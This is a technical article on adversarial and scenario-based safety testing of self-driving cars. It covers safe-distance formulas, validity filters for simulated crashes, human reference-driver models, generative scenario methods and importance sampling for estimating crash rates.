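Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car when that car brakes hard. The car ahead is travelling at speed $v_l$ and brakes at a rate $b_l$, so it stops after $v_l^2/2b_l$ metres. The ego vehicle, at speed $v_f$, does nothing about it for a reaction time $\rho$. In the worst case it is accelerating at a rate $a$ during that time, so it covers $v_f\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ metres and reaches a speed of $v_f + a\rho$. It then brakes at a rate $b_f$. To stop without a collision, it needs a gap at least as long as the difference between the two distances:

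$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_f\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_f + a\rho)^2}{2b_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

RSS deliberately uses a pessimistic following distance. It assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and that the ego vehicle brakes only at a required minimum rate.

For example, a car might cut in at 20 metres per second in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the ego vehicle holds its speed for half a second before braking. If the other car brakes to a stop as soon as it enters the lane, the safe gap is $15 + 75 - 33.3 = 56.7$ metres.

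If the other car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle only has to slow down to match it. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, give distances for this case. Without acceleration during the reaction time, the required gap is

$$d = (v_f - v_l)\rho + \frac{(v_f - v_l)^2}{2b_f}$$

which comes to $5 + 8.3 = 13.3$ metres. Even with instant braking the ego vehicle would need 8.3 metres, so it cannot avoid a closer cut-in by braking.

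| Gap when the car cuts in | The car keeps its speed | The car brakes to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 metres | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| 15 metres | Avoidable | Unavoidable |
| 60 metres | Avoidable | Avoidable |

A crash after the 15-metre cut-in is therefore the driving system's fault if the other car kept its speed, but not if that car braked to a stop. The label also depends on the assumed reaction time. With one second instead of half a second, the ego vehicle would need 18.3 metres even if the other car kept its speed, and the same crash would count as unavoidable. The formulas consider only braking, so a crash can count as unavoidable even if the driving system could have steered into an empty lane.

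Yang and colleagues use these distances to reward the adversary for entering the zone where prompt braking still prevents a crash, rather than the zone where a crash is unavoidable. On average, adversarial cars cut in only about 5 per cent further away than with existing methods.

### Validity rules in DYNASTO

Testers also need to decide which manoeuvres an adversary may fairly attempt. One source of suitable manoeuvres is ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation that grew out of joint work by Japanese carmakers. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) describe its motorway scenarios in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*. The road may be a main carriageway, a merging zone or an exit zone. The ego vehicle may be keeping its lane or changing it, and another vehicle may cut in, cut out, speed up behind or slow down in front. The combinations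 give $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$ scenarios.

The United Nations forum on vehicle regulations wants automated vehicles to cause no injuries that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The ISO list of scenarios helps settle what is foreseeable, and safe-distance formulas help settle what is preventable. Reimann and colleagues combined the two by translating the scenarios into temporal logic formulas and using the RSS distance to define danger. They had to require that each scenario begin safely, because recordings that started with two cars already too close matched most of the temporal logic formulas automatically.

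Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, built a search around rules of this kind. Their method, DYNASTO, puts the ego vehicle and one adversary car on a two-lane motorway in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator. After each collision, the software discards the crash as invalid if the adversary did any of the following:

- cut in ahead of the ego vehicle with less than the safe distance between them
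- braked ahead of it in the same lane with less than the safe distance between them
- accelerated behind it in the same lane.

The rule about cutting in looks like this in temporal logic:

$$\Diamond_{[0,\,T_c]}\;(\text{adversary cuts in} \;\wedge\; \text{gap} < d_{\text{safe}})$$

The diamond means "at some moment", the interval runs from the start to the collision at time $T_c$, and $\wedge$ means "and". As written, the rules cover the whole run, so they may discard too many crashes. If the ego vehicle did not crash during a close cut-in early on but later caused a crash by itself, the cut-in would still make that crash invalid.

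The safe distance, however, assumes that the driving system reacts much faster than a person. Humeniuk and colleagues set its reaction time at 0.2 seconds, assume that both cars brake at 5 metres per second squared, and add a margin of 5 metres. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the safe distance is only 10 metres. A person who took a second to react would cover 25 metres before braking. Some of DYNASTO's valid failures may therefore be crashes that no human driver could have avoided. The short reaction time is based on a market-research article that puts the figure for driving systems at around 0.1 seconds, which is weak evidence for a number that determines many of the labels.

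### A learned adversary and a genetic search

DYNASTO first trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. At each step, the adversary receives the positions and speeds of both cars and chooses to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. It gets a small reward for each step it spends closer than the safe distance, and 30 points for a valid failure. If it causes an invalid crash, it loses one point for every five metres by which its manoeuvre fell short of the safe distance. Ramming is therefore a poor strategy, and the adversary can learn from the size of the penalty how far it was from a fair manoeuvre.

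This training starts from a narrow range of conditions, with both cars at 25 metres per second. DYNASTO then uses a genetic algorithm to vary the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds for the recorded manoeuvres that caused valid failures. The adversary replays these manoeuvres while the driving system responds to the new situation, and the validity rules apply again. A braking manoeuvre that caused a crash from one starting position may cause a different crash when the cars start in other lanes.

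Humeniuk and colleagues tested two driving controllers that other researchers had trained in the same simulator, one among ordinary traffic and one among more defensive drivers. Each search method had 4,000 evaluations, of which DYNASTO used 3,000 for training and 1,000 for the genetic search. They repeated each experiment at least ten times. DYNASTO found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than their learned adversary alone.

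One of the other methods was a learned adversary from earlier work that received the same reward for every crash, valid or not. It could respond to the ego vehicle during the run, yet it found fewer valid failures than a genetic search that fixed all the adversary's manoeuvres in advance. An adversary that Humeniuk and colleagues trained with their validity reward outperformed the genetic search. They conclude that the older adversary did worse because its reward did not direct it towards valid failures. That is plausible, and it suggests that a tester with limited resources should correct the reward before developing a more sophisticated adversary.

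The order of the two stages also mattered. When the researchers trained the adversary and searched over starting conditions at the same time, they found about a tenth fewer failures with one controller. With the other, the joint approach was not significantly better than the learned adversary alone. Both controllers were small networks facing only one other car, so the experiment is good evidence about search methods but provides little evidence about the faults of a commercial driving system.

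### Grouping duplicate failures

DYNASTO found about 200 unique failures for each controller. To remove duplicates, it compares the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before the collision and treats very similar endings as the same failure. Many of the remaining crashes are variants of the same scenario, such as two cut-ins that differ slightly in position.

The software therefore turns each run into a sequence of events, such as "adversary cuts in, adversary brakes, collision". It then calculates the Levenshtein distance between sequences, which is the smallest number of events that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Adding a second braking event to the example gives a distance of 1. The software links each failure to its nearest neighbours with a strength of $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance, so the link strength is 1 for identical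 sequences and 0.25 for sequences three changes apart. The Leiden algorithm, a standard network method, then looks for groups with many strong links inside them and few to the outside.

This reduced the 200 or so failures to about 12 patterns per controller. In some, the ego vehicle changed lane into a car beside it or failed to brake when the car in front slowed. In others, it cut in too closely and the adversary hit it from behind. In one pattern, which appeared only with the controller trained among defensive drivers, the ego vehicle moved away from the adversary and then changed lane into it.

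At the illustrative $200 per investigation used earlier, examining one crash from each pattern would cost $2,400, compared with $40,000 for all 200 crashes. But the patterns, like the outcome scores that Do and colleagues criticised, don't identify the cause of a crash, so engineers would have to examine several crashes from each pattern to be reasonably sure they hadn't missed a second fault.

### A competent human driver as the standard

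Regulators often ask instead whether a competent and careful human driver would have avoided the crash. To find out, testers replace the ego vehicle's driving system with a computer model of such a driver and rerun the scenario.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes two of these reference drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how they work. One follows fixed thresholds. It detects a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, waits 1.15 seconds, and brakes hard if the time to collision is below two seconds. The other uses fuzzy logic to judge the degree of danger. It predicts the cars' paths and brakes gently for a small risk and harder for a large one.

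The threshold model's fixed delay makes it weak against fast cut-ins. In the 15-metre cut-in described above, suppose the other car keeps its speed and has to move half a metre sideways between the point where the model detects it and the lane line. At a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, that takes one second. The model starts braking 0.15 seconds after the car crosses the line, with 13.5 metres left. It needs about 9.5 metres at the braking strength set in the regulation, so it avoids the crash. At 1.5 metres per second, the model has only 6.8 metres left when it starts braking, and it crashes. Many attentive people would react sooner to such an abrupt movement.

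Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, a car cut in and the driver avoided it by braking. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
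| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The fuzzy model avoided every crash but was sometimes too cautious. It braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

A reference driver that brakes too late makes some preventable crashes look unavoidable, which hides faults in the driving system. One that brakes too early can make a crash look preventable when no careful person would have reacted in time. The sample is small and leaves out drivers who swerved or were distracted, but it still shows that the threshold model performs worse than a competent driver in fast cut-ins.

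### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo (2022) compared its driving system with NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a model of a driver who is never tired or distracted. Waymo notes that no such driver exists, since everyone looks away from the road at times, so the standard is higher than average human performance.

NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react. Waymo (2026) introduced a successor in June called ReD, short for Reference Driver, which also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both, and changes its plan as the situation develops. Waymo developed it with TU Delft, and Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the underlying model. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to keep surprise low. The model applies it in a repeating cycle:

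1. It estimates another car's distance and speed from how large the car appears and how fast it grows, and misses changes too small for the human eye to detect.
2. It imagines many possible paths for that car and favours lawful ones until the car breaks a rule.
3. It adds up how badly its current plan is turning out. When the total reaches a threshold, it looks for a new plan.
4. It compares a limited number of plans and picks the one that best balances avoiding a collision against keeping its speed, staying in its lane and driving smoothly.

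In one simulation, the ego vehicle was travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind a car that suddenly braked. The modelled driver took 0.6 seconds to notice the braking, 0.6 seconds to decide to act and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake, a total of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in driving simulators. In one scenario, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane at an angle that left no obvious escape. Most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of runs. In an intersection scenario that the researchers had not used to adjust the model, its collision rates and reaction times were again close to those of the human drivers.

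This is strong evidence that the model behaves like a person in these conflicts, but it does not show that every crash the model has is unavoidable. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate with the oncoming car fell from 82 to 52 per cent. A driving system can also consider more plans than a person, and it does not need time to move a foot between pedals. ReD is therefore better suited to setting a minimum standard than to deciding which crashes engineers may ignore.

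The model is also not yet reliable for the crosswalk scenario. Its visual limits apply to objects straight ahead, and Schumann and colleagues write that it needs further work to represent how people notice a pedestrian stepping in from the side. The model assumes that other road users do not react to the ego vehicle.

### Danger that a good driver would have anticipated

Validity filters can discard crashes that a good driver would have prevented by acting earlier. Suppose a car in the next lane is closing in on a slow lorry. An experienced driver would expect the car to pull out and would ease off. If the driving system keeps going at 30 metres per second and the car cuts in 7 metres ahead at 20 metres per second, the crash counts as unavoidable under the distance formula. If the ego vehicle had already slowed to 25 metres per second, it would have needed only $2.5 + 2.1 = 4.6$ metres to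 avoid the crash, and slowing down would also have left it a larger gap.

The filters described here can miss this kind of mistake because they evaluate the ego vehicle only once the danger is close. Corso and colleagues state that an action can be classified as improper under RSS only when a collision is already imminent. DYNASTO measures the gap when the adversary maneuvers. Neither checks whether the ego vehicle was going too fast beforehand.

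*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes between a careful driver, who recognises risks in good time, and a competent one, who handles critical moments well. The safe-distance filters test only competence. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024), Reddy, Nassif and colleagues similarly argue that scenario testing in general concentrates on avoiding collisions and neglects the wider quality of driving.

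However, people reviewing a crash can easily demand too much anticipation in hindsight. Schumann and colleagues tested a version of their model that had no uncertainty about what the oncoming car would do. This version swerved early and avoided every collision, but they point out that the same swerve could have caused a crash if the other car had returned to its lane. A driving system that brakes for every car that might pull out would also be slow and irritating to drive behind.

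Waymo says that ReD can model how a competent driver avoids getting into a conflict, which would help to answer the objection. The published comparisons with human drivers don't test this, because they all begin with a sudden conflict. The model's assumption that other drivers will follow the rules even delays its response in some cases. When Schumann and colleagues removed this assumption, the model avoided nearly every crash at the intersection but became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic.

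The objection is a good reason to keep the discarded crashes and re-examine them. A tester can restart each one several seconds earlier with the ego vehicle driving slightly slower, and return the crash to the engineers if that precaution prevents it. The tester should also try the same precaution in traffic where nobody cuts in, to check that it doesn't cause needless braking. At the illustrative price of 1.8 cents per run, rerunning 10,000 discarded crashes ten times each would cost $1,800, the same as having engineers investigate nine of them.

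## Scenarios from traffic data, crash reports and generative models

Discarding unfair crashes wastes the simulation runs that produced them. Testers can avoid some of this waste by building scenarios from plausible material, such as recordings of ordinary traffic, reports of real crashes, or scenes from a generative model trained on large amounts of video.

An adversary with no model of human driving soon stops driving like a person. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023) show examples from earlier methods in which cars collide head-on or even rear to rear for no apparent reason. To prevent this, they first train a neural network to imitate recorded drivers, alongside a second network that learns to distinguish the imitation from the recordings. They then train the adversary by reinforcement learning, rewarding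 it for creating danger and penalizing it for departing from what the imitating network would do in the same situation.

### Trading danger against plausibility

Most methods of this kind learn a model of traffic from recordings and then search for scenarios that are both dangerous and likely under the model. In the notation used earlier, the search minimises

$$J(x) = c(x) - \lambda \log p(x)$$

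where $c(x)$ is the score of the run (lower means closer to failure), $p(x)$ is the scenario's probability under the traffic model, and $\lambda$ is the weight on plausibility. Adaptive stress testing also favours likely failures, but in the crosswalk test Koren and colleagues chose the probabilities by hand.

Changing $\lambda$ can change which scenario the search returns. Suppose one scenario ends in a collision (a gap of 0 metres) and has a log-probability of −20, while another misses by 2 metres and has a log-probability of −5. The collision is about three million times less likely. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 2.0 and 2.5, so the search returns the collision, which has the lower total. With $\lambda = 0.2$ they are 4.0 and 3.0, so it returns the near miss. Testers can't determine the right weight from traffic data, so they usually choose one by looking at the scenarios it produces.

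### STRIVE

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presented STRIVE, an influential early method of this type. Its traffic model is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each vehicle's future path into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and can turn such a list back into a path. The model also estimates how probable each list is, given the map and two seconds of past motion. A small change to the latent variables usually gives another path that resembles recorded driving, which is not true of a small change to the positions along the path.

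The search starts from a recorded scene and repeats these steps:

1. Turn the latent variables into six seconds of motion for every vehicle.
2. Run the planner under test in that traffic and record its path.
3. Adjust a stand-in for the planner, inside the traffic model, until its path matches the real one. The planner is a black box, so the stand-in has to supply the gradients.
4. Change the other vehicles' latent variables to bring one of them closer to the stand-in, with penalties for improbable values, for straying far from the original scene and for hitting anything else.

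The planner's behaviour therefore feeds back into generation at every round. A scene with ten vehicles takes six or seven minutes.

STRIVE doesn't choose the adversary in advance. It gives each vehicle a weight that falls steeply with its distance from the planner's car. With two vehicles at a single moment, one 2 metres away and the other 6, the weights are

$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-6}} = 0.98 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-2}+e^{-6}} = 0.02$$

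The nearer vehicle gets almost all of the weight in the push towards a collision. The method then multiplies each vehicle's plausibility penalty by one minus its weight, so the nearer vehicle keeps only 2 per cent of its penalty. Rempe and colleagues did this because their recordings contained no collisions, and the full penalty made crashes hard to produce. As a result, the vehicle that causes the crash is the one least constrained to behave like a human driver, though it still has to obey a simple model of how cars move.

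STRIVE's traffic model nevertheless seems to help. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that altered one car's acceleration directly, testing both against a planner that only replayed a recorded drive. STRIVE's adversaries accelerated about half as hard (0.98 versus 2.00 metres per second squared) and left the drivable area less often (10.8 versus 16.5 per cent of cases).

Against a rule-based planner that reacted to traffic, STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4 per cent of scenes, compared with 1.2 per cent in the same scenes unaltered. The researchers had selected scenes that looked likely to yield a useful crash, so the 27.4 per cent figure measures how efficiently the search finds collisions rather than how safe the planner is. A second search then kept the adversary's path fixed and looked for a path the planner's car could have taken to avoid the collision. It found one for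 86.8 per cent of the collisions, and the method discarded the rest.

The crashes exposed a basic flaw in the planner, which could not change lanes. In most of the head-on and rear-end cases, no parameter settings avoided the collision. Tuning the planner on difficult scenarios as well as ordinary ones reduced its collision rate on new difficult scenarios from 68.6 to 51.4 per cent, but raised it in ordinary traffic from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. Using a separate set of parameters for dangerous moments avoided that increase and still reduced the rate in difficult scenarios to 54.3 per cent.

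### Steering a diffusion model

Many newer methods use diffusion models, the type of network used in many image generators. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on nuPlan, which contains 1,500 hours of human driving. During training, the software adds random noise to recorded paths and the network learns to recover the originals. To generate new traffic, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages.

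A tester can steer this process towards danger without retraining the network. The aim is to draw scenarios from

$$p(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

where $q(x)$ is the distribution of traffic that the model has learned and $E(x)$, called the energy, is low when the adversary does what the tester wants. Taking logarithms gives the same kind of weighted sum as before, except that $\beta$ multiplies the danger instead of the plausibility, so a large $\beta$ has the effect of a small $\lambda$.

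For a cut-in, the energy is the average squared distance between the adversary and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. A path that stays 3.5 metres away in the next lane has an energy of 12.25, and one that stays within a metre of the centre has an energy of at most 1. For braking, the energy penalises the adversary for travelling farther than a steadily falling target speed would allow. At intersections, Pal and colleagues use time to collision, but aim the adversary at where the ego vehicle will soon be, because aiming at its current position often caused abrupt crashes that left no time to react.

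The simulation runs in closed loop:

1. The model receives the map and the recent motion of all the vehicles.
2. It generates the adversary's path from noise in 20 stages. In the later ones, when little noise remains, the gradient of the energy shifts the path.
3. A controller drives the adversary along that path, within the limits of a simple vehicle model.
4. The planner under test responds, the background cars follow a car-following formula, and the cycle begins again.

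Pal and colleagues tested two planners, the existing Diffusion Planner and their own modified version of it, in 25 scenes where the adversary both cut in and braked.

| | Diffusion Planner | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score without the adversary (out of 100) | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| Driving score with the adversary | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| At-fault collisions without the adversary | 4% | 4% |
| At-fault collisions with the adversary | 23% | 26% |

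The score of the planner that did better in ordinary traffic fell far more when the adversary appeared. The planners' collision rates differ by less than one scene in 25, so only the driving scores support a ranking. Pal and colleagues picked the scenes by hand and say they can't fully rule out an unintended bias. A more useful finding for engineers is that both planners relied on the brakes and neither tried to steer around the danger in the cut-in and braking scenarios the researchers examined.

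This adversary reacts to the ego vehicle during a run but learns nothing from one run to the next. The tester chooses the scene, the adversary and the manoeuvre beforehand, whereas in STRIVE the planner's failures determine what comes next. Repeated denoising also takes a lot of computation. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes diffusion methods as currently too slow to supply new scenarios continuously while a driving system trains.

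A learned model can also generate movements that a car cannot make. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) examined a generator trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German motorways. They checked its output against limits on tyre grip, sideways acceleration and sideways jerk, which is how suddenly the sideways acceleration changes. For five of six manoeuvre types, the pass rate for generated paths was within about five percentage points of the rate for recorded ones. The sixth, in which a car crosses several lanes from the left in one movement, was rare in the recordings, and 76.6 per cent of its generated paths stayed within the jerk limit, compared with 98.3 per cent of the recorded ones.

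That result is awkward for adversarial testing, because testers want rare manoeuvres most. But a filter that rejected every path outside the limits would also reject some real driving. Of the recorded drives of that type, 16 per cent failed at least one of the checks, partly because one limit represents comfortable driving rather than the most a car can do.

### From crash reports to test scenarios

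Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few crashes, so some researchers start from crash reports. Companies running automated vehicles in the United States have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Each report combines fixed categories, such as the type of road, with a written account. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, published in June 2026, describes a way to turn these reports into simulations:

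1. **Filter.** Of 2,295 reports, 1,911 had a readable account. In 235 of those, both vehicles were going straight or turning, which the simulator could reproduce.
2. **Make templates.** A template combines the road type, the presence or absence of a work zone, and each vehicle's movement. The 235 crashes fell into 14 templates, and a single one (both vehicles going straight at an intersection, with no work zone) covered 104 of them.
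3. **Group.** An algorithm sorted the crashes into 20 clusters by template and by the wording of the accounts. Each cluster supplied one test.
4. **Write the scenario.** A language model paraphrased an account, leaving out details such as the place and time. In a second step it chose the map, speeds, starting gaps and behaviour of the other car.
5. **Revise.** After a run without a crash, the model received the smallest gap between the vehicles and changed the scenario to reduce it.

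The system under test was the Intelligent Driver Model, the same car-following formula that Koren and colleagues adapted for the crosswalk. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their templates. Four ended in a collision at the first attempt, and all four contained a work zone, though the language model had added one of those work zones by mistake. The formula was designed to follow cars and often drove into traffic cones, so the experiment is better evidence about the method than about any commercial system. Still, only 9 of the 235 crashes involved work zones, so a tester who sampled the reports at random could easily have missed them. Construction closures led California to bar Waymo from its freeways.

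Most of this process happens before the driving system runs. Only the revision in step 5 uses feedback, and the researchers ran it once. It reduced the smallest gap between vehicles in 14 of 16 scenarios, but in all except one the vehicles still stayed more than 3.5 metres apart. Finding similar scenarios that end in a crash would require one of the search algorithms described earlier, which the paper suggests adding.

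In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) produce many more tests from each report, also without feedback. They reduced 387 reports to the California Department of Motor Vehicles to 33 distinct scenarios, then varied the weather, traffic lights, obstacles and other vehicles to make 4,373 scenario files. They ran 1,832 of these on the open-source driving system Autoware and found 1,788 instances of unexpected behaviour, including 1,143 of jerky or uneven driving but only 179 collisions. Each file adds one element to an earlier file, so engineers can compare files to see which addition caused the trouble.

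### Whose mistakes the reports record

Many of these crashes mainly show how people drive. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined American rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Driverless cars struck the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were struck from behind, while the ratio for human drivers was one to one. A tester who reproduces the reports faithfully will therefore simulate many people driving into the back of a stopped or slowing car.

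Researchers know this, but their remedies have drawbacks. Ji and colleagues used a keyword search to remove rear-end collisions, which left 180 of the 387 reports. The search would also remove the rare cases in which the automated car hit another vehicle from behind, and those are the most likely to reveal a fault. In the NHTSA method, the language model replaces unsuitable crashes with plausible alternatives, so the resulting tests are no longer based on real crashes. For one cluster, the account contained no useful details of the crash, so the model generated a fictional one.

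The operators also write the accounts themselves. Jang asked a language model to work out from the text which vehicle had struck the other, and compared its answers with the reported points of contact. The points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. A method that relies on the text could therefore produce a scenario in which another road user makes the mistake that the driving system actually made.

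Human mistakes are still worth simulating, because a driving system has to cope with them every day. A harder problem is that the records reflect the strengths and weaknesses of the cars that were on the road. Waymo's cars accounted for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison. The share of driverless crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share among human drivers' crashes, perhaps because Waymo's cars handle such turns well. A competitor's system might handle them badly, but a test suite built only from these reports would contain few such crashes to test it on. Adding ordinary police-reported crashes would help fill that gap.

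### When a language model writes an impossible scene

Language models can also write scenarios from a plain description, without a crash report. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) starts with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and how serious it would be. A language model then writes simulator code for each hazard before testing begins. Of 200 scenarios, 94.2 per cent had valid code and 91.5 per cent matched the intended meaning.

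Invalid code does little harm because the simulator can't run it. The roughly 17 scenarios that run but don't match the request are more dangerous if nobody notices the mismatch. If the engineer asked for a child running out between parked cars and the model put the child on an open pavement, the driving system may pass easily, and the report will list the hazard as tested.

*TrafficAlign* (2026) compared a model's structured versions of 120 scenario descriptions with versions written by hand. The model most often invented the number of lanes (nine files), followed by whether the road was one-way (four files). Checking the structured versions before use made the tests more effective, raising the collision rate of the driving models under test from 87.3 to 92.5 per cent.

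*PlannerForge* (2026) prevents some of these errors by giving the language model less to do. The model only uses the request to fill in a short form with fixed fields, such as location, road types, traffic density and vehicle mix, and later picks the ego vehicle. Conventional software builds the map and moves the cars, so the model can't invent a lane that leads nowhere. It can still choose heavy traffic when the engineer wanted light traffic. A default value replaces any invalid entry, which may hide that the model misunderstood the request.

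### The Waymo World Model

The methods described so far mostly arrange vehicles on a known map. The Waymo World Model generates the whole scene as camera and lidar data. Waymo announced it in February 2026 and built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Further training enabled it to generate lidar data.

Engineers can control the model in three main ways. They can give it driving actions, to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way. They can set the scene's layout, including the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Or they can describe the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words. The model can also start from an ordinary dashcam video and generate what the sensors on a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

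Waymo says the model can simulate events its cars have never observed because Genie 3 was also trained on other videos. Its examples include a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a drive out of a fire, and a lion. This is an advantage over the other sources, since a traffic model trained on a fleet's recordings has no basis for producing a lion, and crash reports cover only crashes that have already happened.

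However, Waymo has no recording of its own to compare with the result. The videos may show what a lion looks like, but they don't contain the lidar returns from one. If the car fails to detect the simulated lion, the perception software may be at fault, or the model may have generated a pattern of laser points that no real animal would produce. If the car does detect it, the result is just as hard to interpret. Dashcam scenes are easier to check because the video is real. Waymo says that these scenes offer the highest degree of realism, but the model still has to infer the lidar data.

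Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how often the model gets such things wrong. Waymo could get some idea by using the model to recreate events its cars have recorded and comparing the results with the recordings, but a model that simulates cyclists and lorries accurately might still get lions wrong.

The announcement also doesn't describe any system that automatically uses the car's failures to choose the next scene. The car's actions change what the model generates during a run, but judging by Waymo's account, engineers decide which events to simulate. They can test how the car responds to a lion if they think of it, but a more ordinary situation that the car handles badly may go untested because nobody thought of it.

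### Feeding failures back into generated video

Searching for failures with generated video takes a lot of computation because every attempt needs a new video. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, avoid most of this computation by searching first and generating the video afterwards. They copied the planning part of an end-to-end system and attached a small network that feeds it the true positions of nearby vehicles instead of images. The search uses the copy's gradients to steer another car into a collision with the car the planner is driving. The method then looks for an escape path, and it rejected 15 per cent of the attacks because none existed.

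The video generator made videos of only the 50 scenes that remained for each planner. The search took about 30 GPU hours per planner, and the videos took another 70. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a search using the real planner and a new video for every attempt would have taken 4,300 GPU hours.

When the original planners received the generated video, SparseDrive hit the attacking car in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. The copy therefore predicted many real failures but was far from exact. In a separate closed-loop test, retraining on the scenes reduced SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent. That test used reconstructed streets instead of the video generator, so the improvement did not come only from learning the generator's quirks. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points when it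 trained on the scenes designed for SparseDrive, compared with 18.3 on its own scenes, which is good evidence that the feedback mattered.

The shortcut works because in about 96 per cent of both planners' collisions in the closed-loop test, the planner had detected the other car and the failure was in planning. But a search that starts from true positions can't find cases where the cameras would miss an object, a kind of failure that a simulated lion might reveal.

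## Estimating crash rates from adversarial tests

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), a simulated self-driving car crashed in 4.6 per cent of runs among adversarial traffic. Each run was 400 metres long, so the car crashed about once every five miles. In ordinary simulated traffic, the same car with the same software crashed about once every 1.5 million miles.

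A crash count from an adversarial test depends on both how aggressive the adversary was and how well the car drives, so a tester can't compare it with the human crash rate. Comparing it with another driving system's count is also unreliable, because the adversary may have been more effective against one system than the other.

The simplest way to get a real rate is ordinary sampling. The simulated road users follow the naturalistic distribution, which is how often people behave in different ways in ordinary traffic, estimated from recorded driving. The tester divides the number of crashes by the number of runs. But crashes are then as rare in the simulator as they are on the road. Importance sampling is faster. The tester runs dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic, then weights each result to recover the true rate. Importance sampling is a form of rare-event simulation, and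 *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes it as common in studies of scenario-based testing.

### Weighting each crash

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 10,000 approaches to a crosswalk, and the car then hits them 2 per cent of the time. The true crash rate is $0.0001 \times 0.02$, or 2 per million approaches. A tester simulates 1,000 approaches and makes the pedestrian step out in half of them. The car hits about 10 of the 500 pedestrians. Dividing 10 by 1,000 would give a crash rate of 1 per cent, which is 5,000 times too high.

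The correction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a scenario in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. For a step-out it is $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so each crash counts as 0.0002 of a crash. The estimate is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 0.000002$$

or 2 per million, as it should be. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to produce as many crashes.

In general, with $p(x)$ again the probability of scenario $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate after $n$ runs is

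$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ ends in a crash}\}\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The test makes a step-out 5,000 times more common, so weighting each resulting crash by 1/5,000 cancels the increase.

A realistic run contains many decisions by other road users, and its likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for each time step:

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_{k=0}^{T} \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

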